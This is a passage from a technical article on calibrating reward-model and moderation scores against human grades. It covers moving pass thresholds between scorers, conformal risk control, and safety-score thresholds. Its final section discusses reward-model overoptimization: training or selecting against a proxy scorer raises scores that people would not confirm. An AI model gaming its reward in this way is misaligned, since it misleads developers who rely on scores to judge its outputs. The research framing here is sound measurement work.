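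This correlation probably overstates how well one panel's choices would predict another's grades, since the same people gave both judgements in one sitting. Even with the same annotators giving both, preference models trained in early experiments on choices inferred from the grades did worse than those trained on the actual choices.

In 2023, Meta's developers tested how well scores from their helpfulness and safety models for the Llama 2 chat system matched human grades. Three annotators graded each answer on a 7-point scale. For both models, the developers plotted the average score at each grade, with a band of one standard deviation on either side. They judged the scores well calibrated and concluded that they could use them to measure single responses, even though they had trained the models on comparisons.

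Such a plot is good evidence of a relationship, and its averages cover many prompts, so prompt offsets did not hide it. But average scores can rise steadily with the grade even when individual scores predict grades poorly. Suppose scores explain 20% of the variation in grades, and both are roughly bell-shaped. Responses graded one standard deviation above the mean would then score 0.9 standard deviations higher, on average, than those graded one below. The scores at each grade would also have a standard deviation of 0.9, so the lower-graded response would outscore the higher-graded one about 24% of the time.

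Another limitation of the plot is that it shows the typical score for each grade, whereas a team setting a threshold needs to know the likely grades at each score. Those also depend on how common good and bad responses are. Meta's figure therefore supports using average scores to track a system's progress on similar prompts, but it is weak evidence for using scores to accept or reject individual responses.

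### How much of the variation in grades scores explain

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how well each scorer's scores predicted the helpfulness grades of individual responses. For each scorer, they fitted a straight line from scores to grades on some prompts and tested it on others. The table gives the share of the variation in grades that the fitted scores explained.

| Scorer | Learned from | HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer |
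|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Comparisons | 20% | 22% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Comparisons | 22% | 22% |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | Comparisons | 15% | 18% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Ratings | 20% | 40% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | Ratings | 36% | 27% |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | Ratings | 14% | 40% |

Random disagreement between raters accounts for only part of the shortfall. Given that disagreement, any scorer could explain at most 71% of the variation in the ratings for HelpSteer2, and perhaps 62% for HelpSteer, where one person graded each response. The three preference models explained roughly a fifth to a third of those amounts.

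HelpSteer grades have a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, so someone who gave every response the average grade would typically be off by that much. A scorer that explains 22% of the variation reduces the typical error to about 0.8, and one that explains 40% reduces it to about 0.7. That accuracy may be enough to compare averages over thousands of responses, but it is little help in deciding whether a single response deserves a 2 or a 3.

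The three highest figures in the table belong to rating-trained models tested on a dataset that their developers had used in training. On the other dataset, these models explained 14% to 27%, hardly more than the preference models did. Training on one panel's ratings apparently helped much less in predicting a different panel's ratings.

With a single straight line, the fitted scores also varied by the wrong amount between prompts. On HelpSteer, they varied less than people's grades did. On HelpSteer2, they varied noticeably, although people's average grades barely differ between prompts.

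The researchers tried a more flexible formula, a logistic model that predicts the chance of a grade of at least 2 from a response's score and the average score of reference responses to the same prompt. Selecting the top 30% of responses by this probability instead of by raw score changed the average grade of the selected responses by between −0.02 and +0.02 points, with no clear gain for any scorer.

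### Compressed and shifted scales

A scorer may use the same scale as a human panel but distribute its scores differently. *RewardVerse* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared six scorers' scores for AI-generated videos with human ratings from 1 to 5. Two scorers put most videos near the bottom of the scale, and two put many near the top. The fifth gave scores in a few narrow clusters. The sixth spread its scores more widely, but they still didn't match the human distribution.

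The researchers converted the six scorers' different native ranges to a scale of 1 to 5, so some of the shifts may come from that conversion. Compression and shifts are fairly easy to correct when they are the same for every video, because a fitted line can stretch and move a scale. Ties are harder to correct because no conversion can separate equal scores. When one language model wrote its scores as text, two-thirds of the video pairs tied, even after it received explicit criteria.

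The size of the shift can also depend on what the scorer is judging. When an untrained 7-billion-parameter model was given explicit criteria and its scores were computed from its probabilities for each rating, it overrated videos by 0.77 points on average. It overrated pacing by 1.68 points but underrated rhythm by 0.23. There were only 15 videos per criterion, so the individual figures are rough, but subtracting 0.77 from every score would clearly leave large errors.

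A model's scores can follow the order of human ratings more closely while moving further from the ratings themselves. Explicit criteria raised the rank correlation between Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores and human ratings by 0.08, but they also increased the average amount by which its scores were too low from 0.40 to 0.58 points. A team that checks only the correlation with a panel would miss this increase.

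Tang and colleagues then trained the smaller model to match the differences between people's ratings of two videos. Its average error in level fell from +0.61 to +0.16, and its correlation with the ratings rose from 0.24 to 0.51. The improvement in level is encouraging, but training only on differences does not guarantee it.

### Training on grades and satisfaction labels

A developer can also build the panel's zero point into the scorer by training it on ratings, as Wang and colleagues did. To produce their most accurate model, they then trained this scorer on preferences too, which raised its RewardBench result from 93.0 to 93.7. Moving the weights further in the same direction raised it to 94.1.

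The combined model kept what it had learned about quality but lost the 0-to-4 scale, because the preference loss doesn't penalise a model when its scores drift away from the grades. To keep the scale's zero point, a developer would have to keep some penalty on rating errors during the second stage.

The second stage also changed the unit. Annotators had marked each preference as slight, clear or strong, and the loss counted these one, two or three times:

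$$L = -m\,\ln\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Suppose that across many similar pairs, 73% of annotators strongly prefer one kind of response and 27% slightly prefer the other. The ordinary loss gives a best-fitting score difference of about 1.0. The weighted loss gives ln(3 × 73/27), or about 2.1, which corresponds to an 89% preference under the Bradley–Terry formula. A score difference from a model trained with the weighted loss therefore depends on both how many people prefer a response and how strongly they prefer it.

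In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) built the scale from users' reactions instead of annotators' grades. They took conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, and had a language model classify each user's next message as explicit rejection (1), correction of an error (2), positive engagement (3) or explicit satisfaction (4). The model set aside unclear cases, leaving about 186,000 labelled responses.

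The researchers trained their scorer by ordinal regression, so the network estimates the probability that the label exceeds each of 1, 2 and 3. Its score is 1 plus the sum of these three probabilities, which equals the expected label. A score of 2.6 therefore has a defined meaning, but it is only as reliable as the labels. In a preliminary sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, only 1% were clearly positive, so the researchers also counted relevant follow-up questions as positive engagement. Some users ask such questions because the first answer interested them, but others may ask because it was unclear.

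On held-out conversations, the scorer was better than several conventional preference models at separating responses that users had received well from those they hadn't. The 948 conversations had different prompts, so the test required scores that were comparable across prompts. However, the test labels came from the same automated procedure as the scorer's training labels, which favours the scorer.

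Modrzejewski and Radzikowski provide a more independent test. They used the 8-billion-parameter WildReward model to select the top 30% of HelpSteer responses, which had an average human grade of 3.24. The average was 3.20 to 3.33 for selections made with their six main scorers and 2.83 for random selection. The model's scores were clearly useful across prompts, but its advantage over preference models did not appear in this panel's grades.

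Peng and colleagues also report good calibration on pairs of responses. They used half the pairs to fit a logistic curve that predicts the chance of being right from the score difference, then tested it on the other half. Its predictions were off by 2.8 percentage points on average, compared with 8.8 for ArmoRM. This supports the fitted curve, but it doesn't show that the original score differences had the right unit.

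### Does learning the average grades help?

Published scorers differ in too many ways to show whether a built-in zero improves selection. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski isolated its effect by training three versions of the same scorer on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts, each with four graded responses. The first version learned from both parts of the squared error: the differences between a prompt's responses, and the gap between their average score and average grade. They shuffled the average grades between prompts for the second version and left the gap out of the error for the third.

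All three versions used the same starting models, settings and random seeds. The researchers then had each version select the top 30% of responses to 1,123 new prompts. These are the results for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, averaged over five seeds:

| Version | Accuracy on pairs from one prompt | Average grade of selected responses |
|---|---|---|
| Correct averages | 75.3% | 3.345 |
| Shuffled averages | 74.7% | 3.234 |
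| No averages | 76.1% | 3.226 |

The responses selected by the version with correct averages had grades about 0.12 points higher than those selected by the version with none (interval 0.07 to 0.16), although it was slightly less accurate within prompts. Random selection would have given an average grade of 2.850, so learning the averages accounted for about a quarter of the best version's gain over chance. Results were similar for the smaller, 0.6-billion-parameter model, where correct averages raised grades by 0.10 points compared with no averages and 0.12 compared with shuffled ones. The correct averages gave the best results with every seed.

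The raters for the new prompts came from the same HelpSteer project as those for the training prompts, so this experiment doesn't test whether the zero holds for another panel. In an earlier experiment that comes closer to such a test, the researchers trained on HelpSteer2 pairs and tested on HelpSteer. Correct averages still improved the selection by 0.06 points over no averages and 0.08 over shuffled ones. The advantage over Bradley–Terry training was larger (0.18 points), but that comparison also changed the loss and the training settings.

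Learning the averages mattered much less for choosing between responses to the same prompt. When each version in the earlier experiment picked the best of four responses, correct averages improved the grade by only 0.02 points over shuffled ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A developer who uses a scorer only for best-of-*n* selection has little reason to collect grades for this purpose.

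### Which panel?

HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 both use a 0-to-4 scale for helpfulness, but only HelpSteer's ratings differ much from prompt to prompt. The contrast is greater for verbosity, where differences between prompts account for 46% of the variation in HelpSteer's training data and none in HelpSteer2's.

A likely reason is that HelpSteer's raters graded each response on its own, while HelpSteer2's saw two responses to the same prompt. A rater who sees two long answers together may call the longer one wordy and the other concise. Grades given this way partly reflect how the two responses compare. This explanation is uncertain because the datasets also had different raters and sources of responses.

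Two panels can also disagree about which response is better, and refitting the cut-points cannot fix that. Users often react badly when a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, even if the refusal is what the developer wants. Peng and colleagues found about 572 such cases among their labels, roughly 0.3% of the final dataset, and corrected them. With the corrections, their 4-billion-parameter model scored the proper refusal higher in 90.4% of test pairs, up from 28.5% without them. But its accuracy on harmless requests, where the helpful answer should score higher, fell from 97.0% to 72.0%.

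Neither version matches "the human scale", because users and safety reviewers would rank some of these responses in opposite orders. A team that reports scores in human terms should therefore say who the raters were and what instructions they received. It should also say how many people graded each response, whether they saw it alone or beside another, and what mix of systems produced the responses.

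Researchers in machine translation faced a similar choice between comparisons and grades. At WMT, the field's main annual evaluation, people used to rank several translations of the same sentence. The rankings showed which systems were better, but not whether any of them was good. In 2016 the organisers kept the rankings but also had people grade one translation at a time on a 100-point scale. The two methods ordered the systems very similarly, and direct grading became the main method the following year. Direct grading also made it easier to check crowdworkers, for instance by including deliberately damaged translations that a careful rater should mark down.

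The organisers expressed each rater's grades in standard deviations from that rater's average to remove differences in leniency. This made raters comparable, but it also removed the fixed zero. If every system improved by five points the next year and raters graded accordingly, the standardised results would be the same. Only the raw grades would show the improvement, and only if the new raters were as strict as the old ones.

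## Moving a pass threshold to a new scorer

Before a team moves a threshold to a new scorer, it has to know what the threshold was for. A threshold of 2.0 might be meant to accept half of all responses, to keep bad responses rare among those accepted, or to reject most bad responses. Although a single threshold can meet all three goals on the old scorer, the new scorer usually needs a separate threshold for each.

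### One old threshold, several new ones

Suppose people label ten responses as good or bad, and both scorers score them. The old threshold is 2.0.

| Response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Good | Good | Bad | Good | Good | Bad | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Old scorer | 3.4 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| New scorer | 8 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

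The old threshold accepts responses 1 to 5. One of those five is bad, and the threshold catches the other three bad responses. No threshold on the new scorer gives the same three results:

| What the team preserves | Threshold | Pass rate | Bad responses among those accepted | Bad responses caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Old scorer) | 2.0 | 50% | 20% | 75% |
| Pass rate | 5 | 50% | 40% | 50% |
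| Share of bad responses caught | 6 | 40% | 25% | 75% |
| At most 20% bad among those accepted | 7 | 30% | 0% | 100% |

Percentile matching would set the threshold at 5, because it preserves the pass rate and doesn't use the labels. That suits a developer who needs a fixed amount of training data. But it would double the rate of bad responses among those accepted, which matters more if users will read them. If one missed bad response could do serious harm, the share of bad responses caught is probably the right thing to preserve.

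The three results are linked. If *p* is the share of all responses that are bad, *a* the pass rate and *q* the share of accepted responses that are bad, then

$$\text{share of bad responses caught} = 1-\frac{aq}{p}$$

For the old threshold this is 1 − (0.5 × 0.2)/0.4, or 75%. A team can therefore preserve all three only if the new scorer lets through the same number of bad responses at the old pass rate. A more accurate scorer gives the team a choice. A perfect one could accept all six good responses here and none of the bad ones, which improves on the old threshold on all three measures, including the pass rate.

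### Llama 2's safety threshold

Meta used a threshold of this kind to train Llama 2. The safety model supplied the reward for prompts that Meta had tagged as likely to draw unsafe answers, and for any response with a safety score below 0.15. The helpfulness model supplied the reward for all other responses.

On Meta's own safety test set, 89% of the responses that scored below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe (a precision of 0.89), and 55% of all the unsafe responses scored below it (a recall of 0.55).

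A score of 0.15 is the logistic function of the model's raw score, ln(0.15/0.85) or about −1.73, although it looks like a probability. The score depends on where the model's zero lies, which comparison data does not determine. A predicted preference avoids this problem because it depends only on the difference between two raw scores.

Suppose Meta had retrained the model and every raw score had come out 1 point higher. The new model would predict the same preferences, but responses that used to score 0.15 would now score 0.32. A team that kept the threshold at 0.15 would catch only responses that used to score below 0.06.

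Two models that rank responses about equally well can give quite different results at the same threshold. Meta trained its safety model with and without an extra loss term that taught it to tell safe responses from unsafe ones. At a threshold of 0.5, which is a raw score of zero, the model caught 73.0% of unsafe responses without the extra term and 90.4% with it. Average accuracy on pairs hardly changed, at 63.7% without the term and 64.5% with it. The extra term also makes the zero less arbitrary, because it ties the scores to safety labels.

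### When bad responses are rarer than in the test set

The precision of 0.89 depends on both the scorer and the share of test responses that were unsafe. If, for example, half of 10,000 responses were unsafe, the threshold would catch 2,750 of the 5,000 unsafe ones. At a precision of 0.89, it would also reject about 340 of the 5,000 safe ones, or 6.8%.

If only 5% of 10,000 responses are unsafe and the error rates stay the same, the threshold rejects 275 of the 500 unsafe responses and about 646 (6.8%) of the 9,500 safe ones. Of the 921 rejected responses, 275 are unsafe, so the precision is about 0.30.

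| Share of all responses that are unsafe | Unsafe among those rejected | Unsafe among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 33% |
| 5% | 30% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 8% | 0.5% |

The scorer, the threshold and the recall are the same in every row. To get back to a precision of 0.89 when 5% of responses are unsafe, the team would have to cut the share of safe responses rejected from 6.8% to about 0.4% while still catching as many unsafe ones. Any threshold on the same scorer is unlikely to achieve that.

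The error rates may also change. Test sets often contain blatant examples, and a scorer may miss more of the subtle ones that turn up in use. So a team should compare the two scorers' precision on the same responses, drawn from the population in which it will use the threshold.

### The same scorer on different responses

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested whether a threshold still works on different responses when the scorer stays the same. They split the HelpSteer prompts in half, set each scorer's threshold to accept about 30% of responses on one half, and applied it to the other half and to HelpSteer2. They then repeated this with the halves swapped, so each cell below has two figures. "Low-rated" responses are accepted responses that people graded 0 or 1 out of 4 for helpfulness.

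| Scorer | Accepted, other half | Accepted, HelpSteer2 | Low-rated, original half | Low-rated, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 26%, 33% | 46%, 49% | 0.4%, 2.2% | 4.0%, 4.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 30%, 30% | 33%, 32% | 0.9%, 3.1% | 3.5%, 3.6% |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | 30%, 31% | 49%, 50% | 0.4%, 2.6% | 6.7%, 6.6% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 26%, 35% | 54%, 57% | 0.4%, 1.8% | 4.5%, 4.4% |
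| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 27%, 32% | 58%, 60% | 1.3%, 2.2% | 3.4%, 3.8% |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 29%, 34% | 54%, 57% | 0.4%, 1.7% | 8.0%, 8.5% |

On the other half of HelpSteer, the thresholds accepted 26% to 35% of responses. On HelpSteer2, five of the six scorers accepted 46% to 60%. A fixed threshold should accept more responses if the responses are better, so a higher pass rate isn't necessarily a mistake. The rate of low-rated responses is more informative, and it rose for all six scorers.

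According to the paper, this rate stayed within five percentage points of its original value for four of the six. That is a lenient standard when the original rates were so low. ArmoRM meets it even though its rate rose about tenfold, from 0.4% to 4.5%. But each threshold accepted only about 230 responses on the original half, so 0.4% is a single response, and the true rate could easily have been 2%.

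The average grade of the accepted responses barely changed, ranging from 3.17 to 3.38 on the original halves and from 3.19 to 3.39 on HelpSteer2. A team that monitors only the average could therefore miss a large change in the number of poor responses that get through. HelpSteer2 also had different raters, so some of the increase in poor responses may reflect stricter grading.

### Choosing the new threshold

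If a threshold can fail like this without a change of scorer, a team can't rely on a conversion formula to move it to a new one. A converted threshold is a reasonable starting point, but the team needs fresh labels to set the final value:

1. Write down the guarantee, such as "at most 5% of accepted responses are bad", and say which users and prompts it covers.
2. Draw a random sample of responses from that population, including ones that the old threshold rejects. Have people label them without seeing the scores, and score them with both scorers.
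3. Find the lowest threshold on the new scorer that meets the guarantee in the sample.
4. Calculate a confidence bound on the error rate, and raise the threshold if the bound is above the limit.
5. Review the responses on which the old and new decisions differ.

The sample in step 2 needs to include responses that the old threshold rejects, because the new scorer will accept some of them. If a log contains only responses that the old threshold accepted, you can't use it to estimate how many of the newly accepted ones are bad.

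The labels also show whether the guarantee is achievable. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum share of responses that any method must reject. If a share *μ* of all responses is bad and the team will tolerate a share *α* among those it accepts, then

$$\text{share rejected} \ge \frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

If 10% of responses are bad and at most 2% of those that pass may be bad, the team must reject at least 8.2% of all responses, even with a perfect scorer. A real scorer also rejects some good responses, so the actual figure will be higher. If the team can't reject that many, it needs a system that produces fewer bad responses, since a different threshold won't help.

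Step 4 matters because a low error rate in a sample may be luck. Suppose a threshold accepts 500 sampled responses, and 15 of them (3%) are bad. An exact binomial calculation gives 90% confidence that the true rate is below about 4.2%. Kotte's simplest bound uses Hoeffding's inequality, which adds a margin of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where *n* is the number of accepted responses and *δ* is the accepted chance of being wrong, here 0.1. The margin is 5.5 points, so the bound is 8.5%. A second formula, which takes account of how much the losses vary, gives 6.3%. These two also work when errors come in degrees, such as the fraction of facts a response gets wrong. For simple good-or-bad labels, the exact calculation is better.

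All these bounds assume that the team chose the threshold before looking at the labels. If it tries 200 thresholds and keeps the lowest one that passes, it is more likely to keep one that passed by luck. Kotte avoids this by starting with the strictest threshold, testing each one in turn at the same confidence level, and stopping at the first failure. This keeps the overall chance of approving a threshold that breaks the guarantee at or below *δ*. The team can also choose the threshold on half of the sample and calculate the bound on the other half.

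A guarantee about the share of bad responses caught needs a larger sample, because only the bad responses can be used to estimate that share. If 5% of responses are bad, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 50 bad ones, and an estimate that the threshold catches 80% would have a margin of error of about 11 points either way. The team can label extra responses with scores near the likely threshold if it gives them less weight to correct for the oversampling.

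Step 5 shows the effect of the change with little labeling, because responses that both scorers accept or both reject don't affect the comparison. The number of bad responses accepted changes by the number of bad responses newly accepted minus the number newly rejected. If the scorers decide differently on 6% of 10,000 responses, people need to label only those 600 to count the change exactly.

In the ten-response example, moving to a threshold of 7 would newly accept one good response (7) and newly reject two good responses (2 and 5) and one bad one (3). The team would have to decide whether removing one bad response is worth a net loss of one good one. Reading the responses can also reveal a pattern that doesn't show in the error rates, such as most of the newly rejected responses being in one language.

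### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control is another way to choose a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. It makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution or the quality of the scorer. The team assigns each labelled response a loss, such as 1 if the threshold accepts it and it is bad, and 0 otherwise. It then picks the lowest threshold *λ* for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R_n(\lambda)+\frac{B}{n+1}\le \alpha$$

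where $\hat R_n(\lambda)$ is the average loss over the *n* labelled responses, *B* is the largest possible loss and *α* is the target. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) contains the proof that the expected loss on the next response is then at most *α*.

With 999 labelled responses and a target of 2%, the condition becomes (*k* + 1)/1,000 ≤ 0.02, where *k* is the number of bad responses accepted. The team can therefore lower the threshold until it accepts 19 bad responses. The extra 1 is for the next response, which has no label yet. It is counted as a bad response that was accepted, and even then such responses must make up at most 2% of the 1,000.

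This limits the share of all responses that are both bad and accepted. If the threshold accepts only 20% of responses, up to 10% of the accepted ones could be bad. To guarantee that the threshold catches a minimum share of bad responses, the team can apply the same rule to the bad responses alone. With 99 bad responses and a 10% limit on misses, the threshold may miss at most nine.

The rule does not directly cover the share of bad responses among those accepted, which is often what a team wants to guarantee. The proof requires that a stricter threshold never increases the loss, but this share can increase. In the ten-response example, raising the new scorer's threshold from 2 to 5 removes three good responses and no bad ones, so the bad share rises from 25% to 40%.

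*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) deals with this case, but its guarantee holds only approximately, for large samples. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes replacing each response's loss at a threshold with its largest loss at that threshold or any stricter one. This keeps the guarantee for small samples but can make the threshold much too strict. Kotte's strictest-first test is simpler for this purpose because it doesn't need the error rate to fall steadily.

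*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guarantee is an average over all the samples the team might have drawn, as well as over the next response, but a team draws only one sample. In the example with 999 responses, the true rate for the chosen threshold would usually be between 1.2% and 3.0%, and would exceed 2% a little under half the time. A team that wants to be 90% sure about the threshold it uses needs a confidence bound instead.

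The other limit is the assumption that future responses resemble the sample. The labelled responses and the next one must be exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely. A new group of users or a new version of the system breaks this assumption. The assumption also fails if the sample has several responses to each prompt and the team treats them as independent. Taking one response per prompt avoids this.

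When the assumption fails, the error rate can exceed the target. Kotte tested language models that extract data, answer questions and classify text, using confidence measures as the scores. When Kotte set a threshold on one dataset and applied it to another, the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. These were hard cases, in which the models' overall error rate was already above the target.

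An adaptive method that adjusts the threshold after each labelled response did no better in those cases, though Kotte reports that it helped with gradual change. The printed formula lowers the threshold after an error, which would let more bad responses through, so anyone copying it should reverse the sign. If the experiments used the formula as printed, their results are weak evidence of how well adaptive methods can work.

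Guarantees were hard to obtain even when the dataset stayed the same. Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target. At strict targets, the three bounds yielded a guaranteed threshold in only 51, 72 and 80 cases, mainly because the models made too many errors for any threshold to meet the target without heavy rejection.

### A zero that comes from safety labels

A developer can also give the threshold a meaning during training. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained a "cost model" that gives harmful responses high scores. Crowdworkers first labelled each response safe or unsafe. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence or privacy violation. They then said which of two responses was more harmful. The loss for a pair combines both kinds of information:

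$$L=-\ln\sigma(c_{\text{worse}}-c_{\text{better}})-\ln\sigma(s_{\text{worse}}\,c_{\text{worse}})-\ln\sigma(s_{\text{better}}\,c_{\text{better}})$$

Here *c* is a response's cost, and *s* is +1 if people labelled the response unsafe and −1 if they labelled it safe. The last two terms push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. They work like comparisons with an imaginary response that has zero cost and lies on the boundary between safe and unsafe.

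The labels also remove the free offset for each prompt, as human grades do. If a safe response has a cost of −1, adding 3 to every cost for that prompt raises the response's label term from 0.31 to 2.13.

Two cost models trained this way under the same labelling rules should both give a score of zero when there is an even chance that people would call the response unsafe. A threshold at zero is therefore much easier to carry over than one on an ordinary preference model, although zero means something different if the new labellers use a broader definition of harm. Other scores are less comparable, because a cost of −3 depends on how consistently people labelled and compared the responses and on how long the developer trained the model. The team's helpfulness model has no comparable zero because it learned from comparisons without safe or unsafe labels.

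Scorers that share a threshold of zero can still have different error rates. Over three rounds of training, Dai and colleagues' cost models put 95.6%, 84.5% and 85.9% of test responses on the correct side of zero, while their accuracy at ranking pairs stayed between 74% and 76%. From the second round, the researchers added prompts from people trying to provoke harmful answers, so the later test responses were probably harder to classify.

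When the researchers trained the language model, they lowered the upper limit on its average cost from 0 in the first round to −3 in the next two. An average doesn't determine how many responses are harmful. If 90% of responses had a cost of −4 and 10% had a cost of 6, the average would be −3, but one response in ten would still be on the unsafe side of zero. Crowdworkers' labels are better evidence of safety. They labelled 2.45% of the final system's responses harmful, compared with 53.08% for the starting model.

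*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that comparisons can push a safe response's cost above zero, which marks it as unsafe. In its example, people label a response safe but judge it more harmful than another safe response whose cost is −0.9. With about five responses per prompt, the best-fitting cost for the first response is about 0.1. This calculation appears to give comparisons twice as much weight as labels. In Dai and colleagues' printed loss, each pair includes the labels of both its responses, so comparisons and labels count equally. With equal weights, the same calculation gives −0.45. The problem therefore seems to depend on how a developer weights comparisons and labels, so the weights are worth checking before relying on zero as the threshold.

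It also helps to check whether a cost model was trained with safety labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) treats responses with a cost above 0 as harmful and describes its cost model as trained with the Bradley–Terry loss on harmfulness preferences. If a model learns only from such preferences, nothing in the data makes zero the boundary between safe and harmful.

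### What providers of moderation scores advise

Many teams use a provider's scorer instead of training one. Moderation services, for example, score text for categories such as violence or self-harm, and customers can set their own thresholds. If the provider replaces the model, customers will be applying thresholds they chose for the old model to the new model's scores.

At least two large providers warn about this. OpenAI says it plans to keep upgrading its moderation model, so custom policies based on category scores "may need recalibration over time". Mistral gives a similar warning in *Moderation & Guardrailing*. It also says it chose its default thresholds to perform best on an internal test set, so even customers who keep the defaults can't assume the same error rates on their own traffic.

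Moderation scores usually run from 0 to 1 and look more stable than raw preference scores, but an upgrade can change what they mean. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* says that the company calibrated the new model's scores to reflect how likely content is to belong to a category. That makes thresholds easier to interpret, but a customer who tuned a threshold of 0.4 on the previous model has no reason to expect 0.4 to flag the same content on the new one.

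Explicit version names make such changes easier to manage. An example configuration from Mistral specifies a model version and blocks content that scores above 0.1 for sexual material or self-harm. Mistral has since deprecated this configuration and tells customers to use its second version. A customer could copy the 0.1 threshold across without getting an error, but would need labelled examples to check whether it still blocks the same content.

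Transloadit, a company that sells file-processing services, advises customers to test a new threshold in "shadow mode", logging its decisions while the old threshold still determines what is blocked. The company's guide gives no data to support this advice, but the log would show where the two thresholds disagree, which is what a team needs to review. If a provider updates its model without changing the version name, a customer can detect the change by rescoring a fixed set of labelled responses every week.

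## How training or selecting against a scorer breaks the conversion

A conversion from scorer A's scale to scorer B's, fitted on ordinary responses, usually overestimates B's scores once a developer uses A to choose responses or train a system. Selecting or training for high A scores favours both good responses and ones that A overrates. The converted scores will also overstate how highly people would rate the responses.

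### What selection does to a score

Suppose scorers A and B each give a response a score equal to its true quality plus an error. Among the responses to one prompt, quality and the two errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A's and B's scores then have the same mean and standard deviation, so matching these converts a score of 2.5 on A to 2.5 on B.

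Now a developer has a system write *n* responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest A score.

| Responses per prompt | Selected response's average A score, before and after conversion | Its actual average on B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 |

The selected responses are better than average, but only half of their lead on A comes from quality. The other half comes from A's error, which B doesn't share. With a threshold of 2.0 on both scorers, 73% of the best-of-16 responses pass on A and about 28% pass on B. Among unselected responses, 8% pass on each scorer, so a check on those responses would not have revealed the problem.

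Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. If quality *q* and error *e* are independent and bell-shaped, and the errors average zero, the expected quality of a response with score *s* is

$$E[q \mid s] = \mu + \frac{\text{Var}(q)}{\text{Var}(q)+\text{Var}(e)}\,(s-\mu)$$

where *μ* is the mean quality. The fraction is one half in the example.

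Regression shrinks scores in the same way, so a regression from A to B would correctly predict 1.25 for the best-of-16 responses. Selecting on A changes which A scores are common, but it doesn't change the B scores of responses with a given A score. A team that uses A only for selection can therefore predict the average B score with a regression, if it fits the regression within prompts and has enough high-scoring responses.

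Eisenstein and colleagues provide data on this. They had their 25 preference models, which often disagreed about the best of 16 responses, score one another's choices. These are the average scores for summaries of Reddit posts, using models with 3 billion parameters:

| Responses per prompt | Score from the model that chose | Score from models with the same pretraining | Score from models with different pretraining |
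|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

When the model chooses among 16 responses, its own score rises by 1.78 points and the score from differently pretrained models rises by 1.35, or 76% as much. The share is the same with 4 and 64 responses. The formula predicts a constant share, so a single correction factor would have worked for every *n*. But all these models learned from the same human comparisons and probably share some errors, so people would probably confirm less than 76% of the gain.

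### What training adds

If selecting on bell-shaped errors were the only problem, responses with higher scores would always be better on average, though by less than the scores suggest. Training can do more damage because it produces kinds of responses that were not in the preference model's training data. For instance, longer answers may be better throughout that data, so the preference model learns to reward length. A system trained against it can then write answers far longer than any in the data, beyond the point where extra length improves them.

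Gao and colleagues measured this at OpenAI. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a preference model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller preference models on those labels. To put all the models on a common scale, they set the starting system's average score to zero on each model, then rescaled the smaller models' scores to predict the large model's preferences as well as possible on held-out pairs. This rescaling is much like using human choices to set the unit, and they fitted it on ordinary responses.

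They then optimised against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and fell. Its gain followed one formula for best-of-*n* selection and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

Here *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the system's responses have drifted from those of the starting system. For best-of-*n* selection, the divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 1.8 for 16 responses and 10 for 60,000. The constants *α* and *β* depend on the preference model. Larger models and more comparisons delayed or reduced the decline. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using results for up to 1,000 responses, then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

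After the large model's score peaks, a higher score on the smaller model goes with a lower score on the large one. No increasing function can fit the scores both before and after the peak, so refitting a single conversion on the whole run would not help. To convert a score, the team would also need to know how far training had gone.

Eisenstein and colleagues saw a similar decline with preference models trained on human comparisons. They trained summarisation systems with different penalties on drift and scored the results with a larger preference model. When they trained against their smallest preference models, weakening the penalty from 0.5 to 0.1 raised the average score from −0.97 to −0.40, but weakening it to 0.01 lowered the score to −1.78. With the 3-billion-parameter models, the score kept rising as the penalty weakened over the same range. A weak penalty also made the preference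 models' rankings diverge more during training.

### The two-halves experiment and predicted Elo

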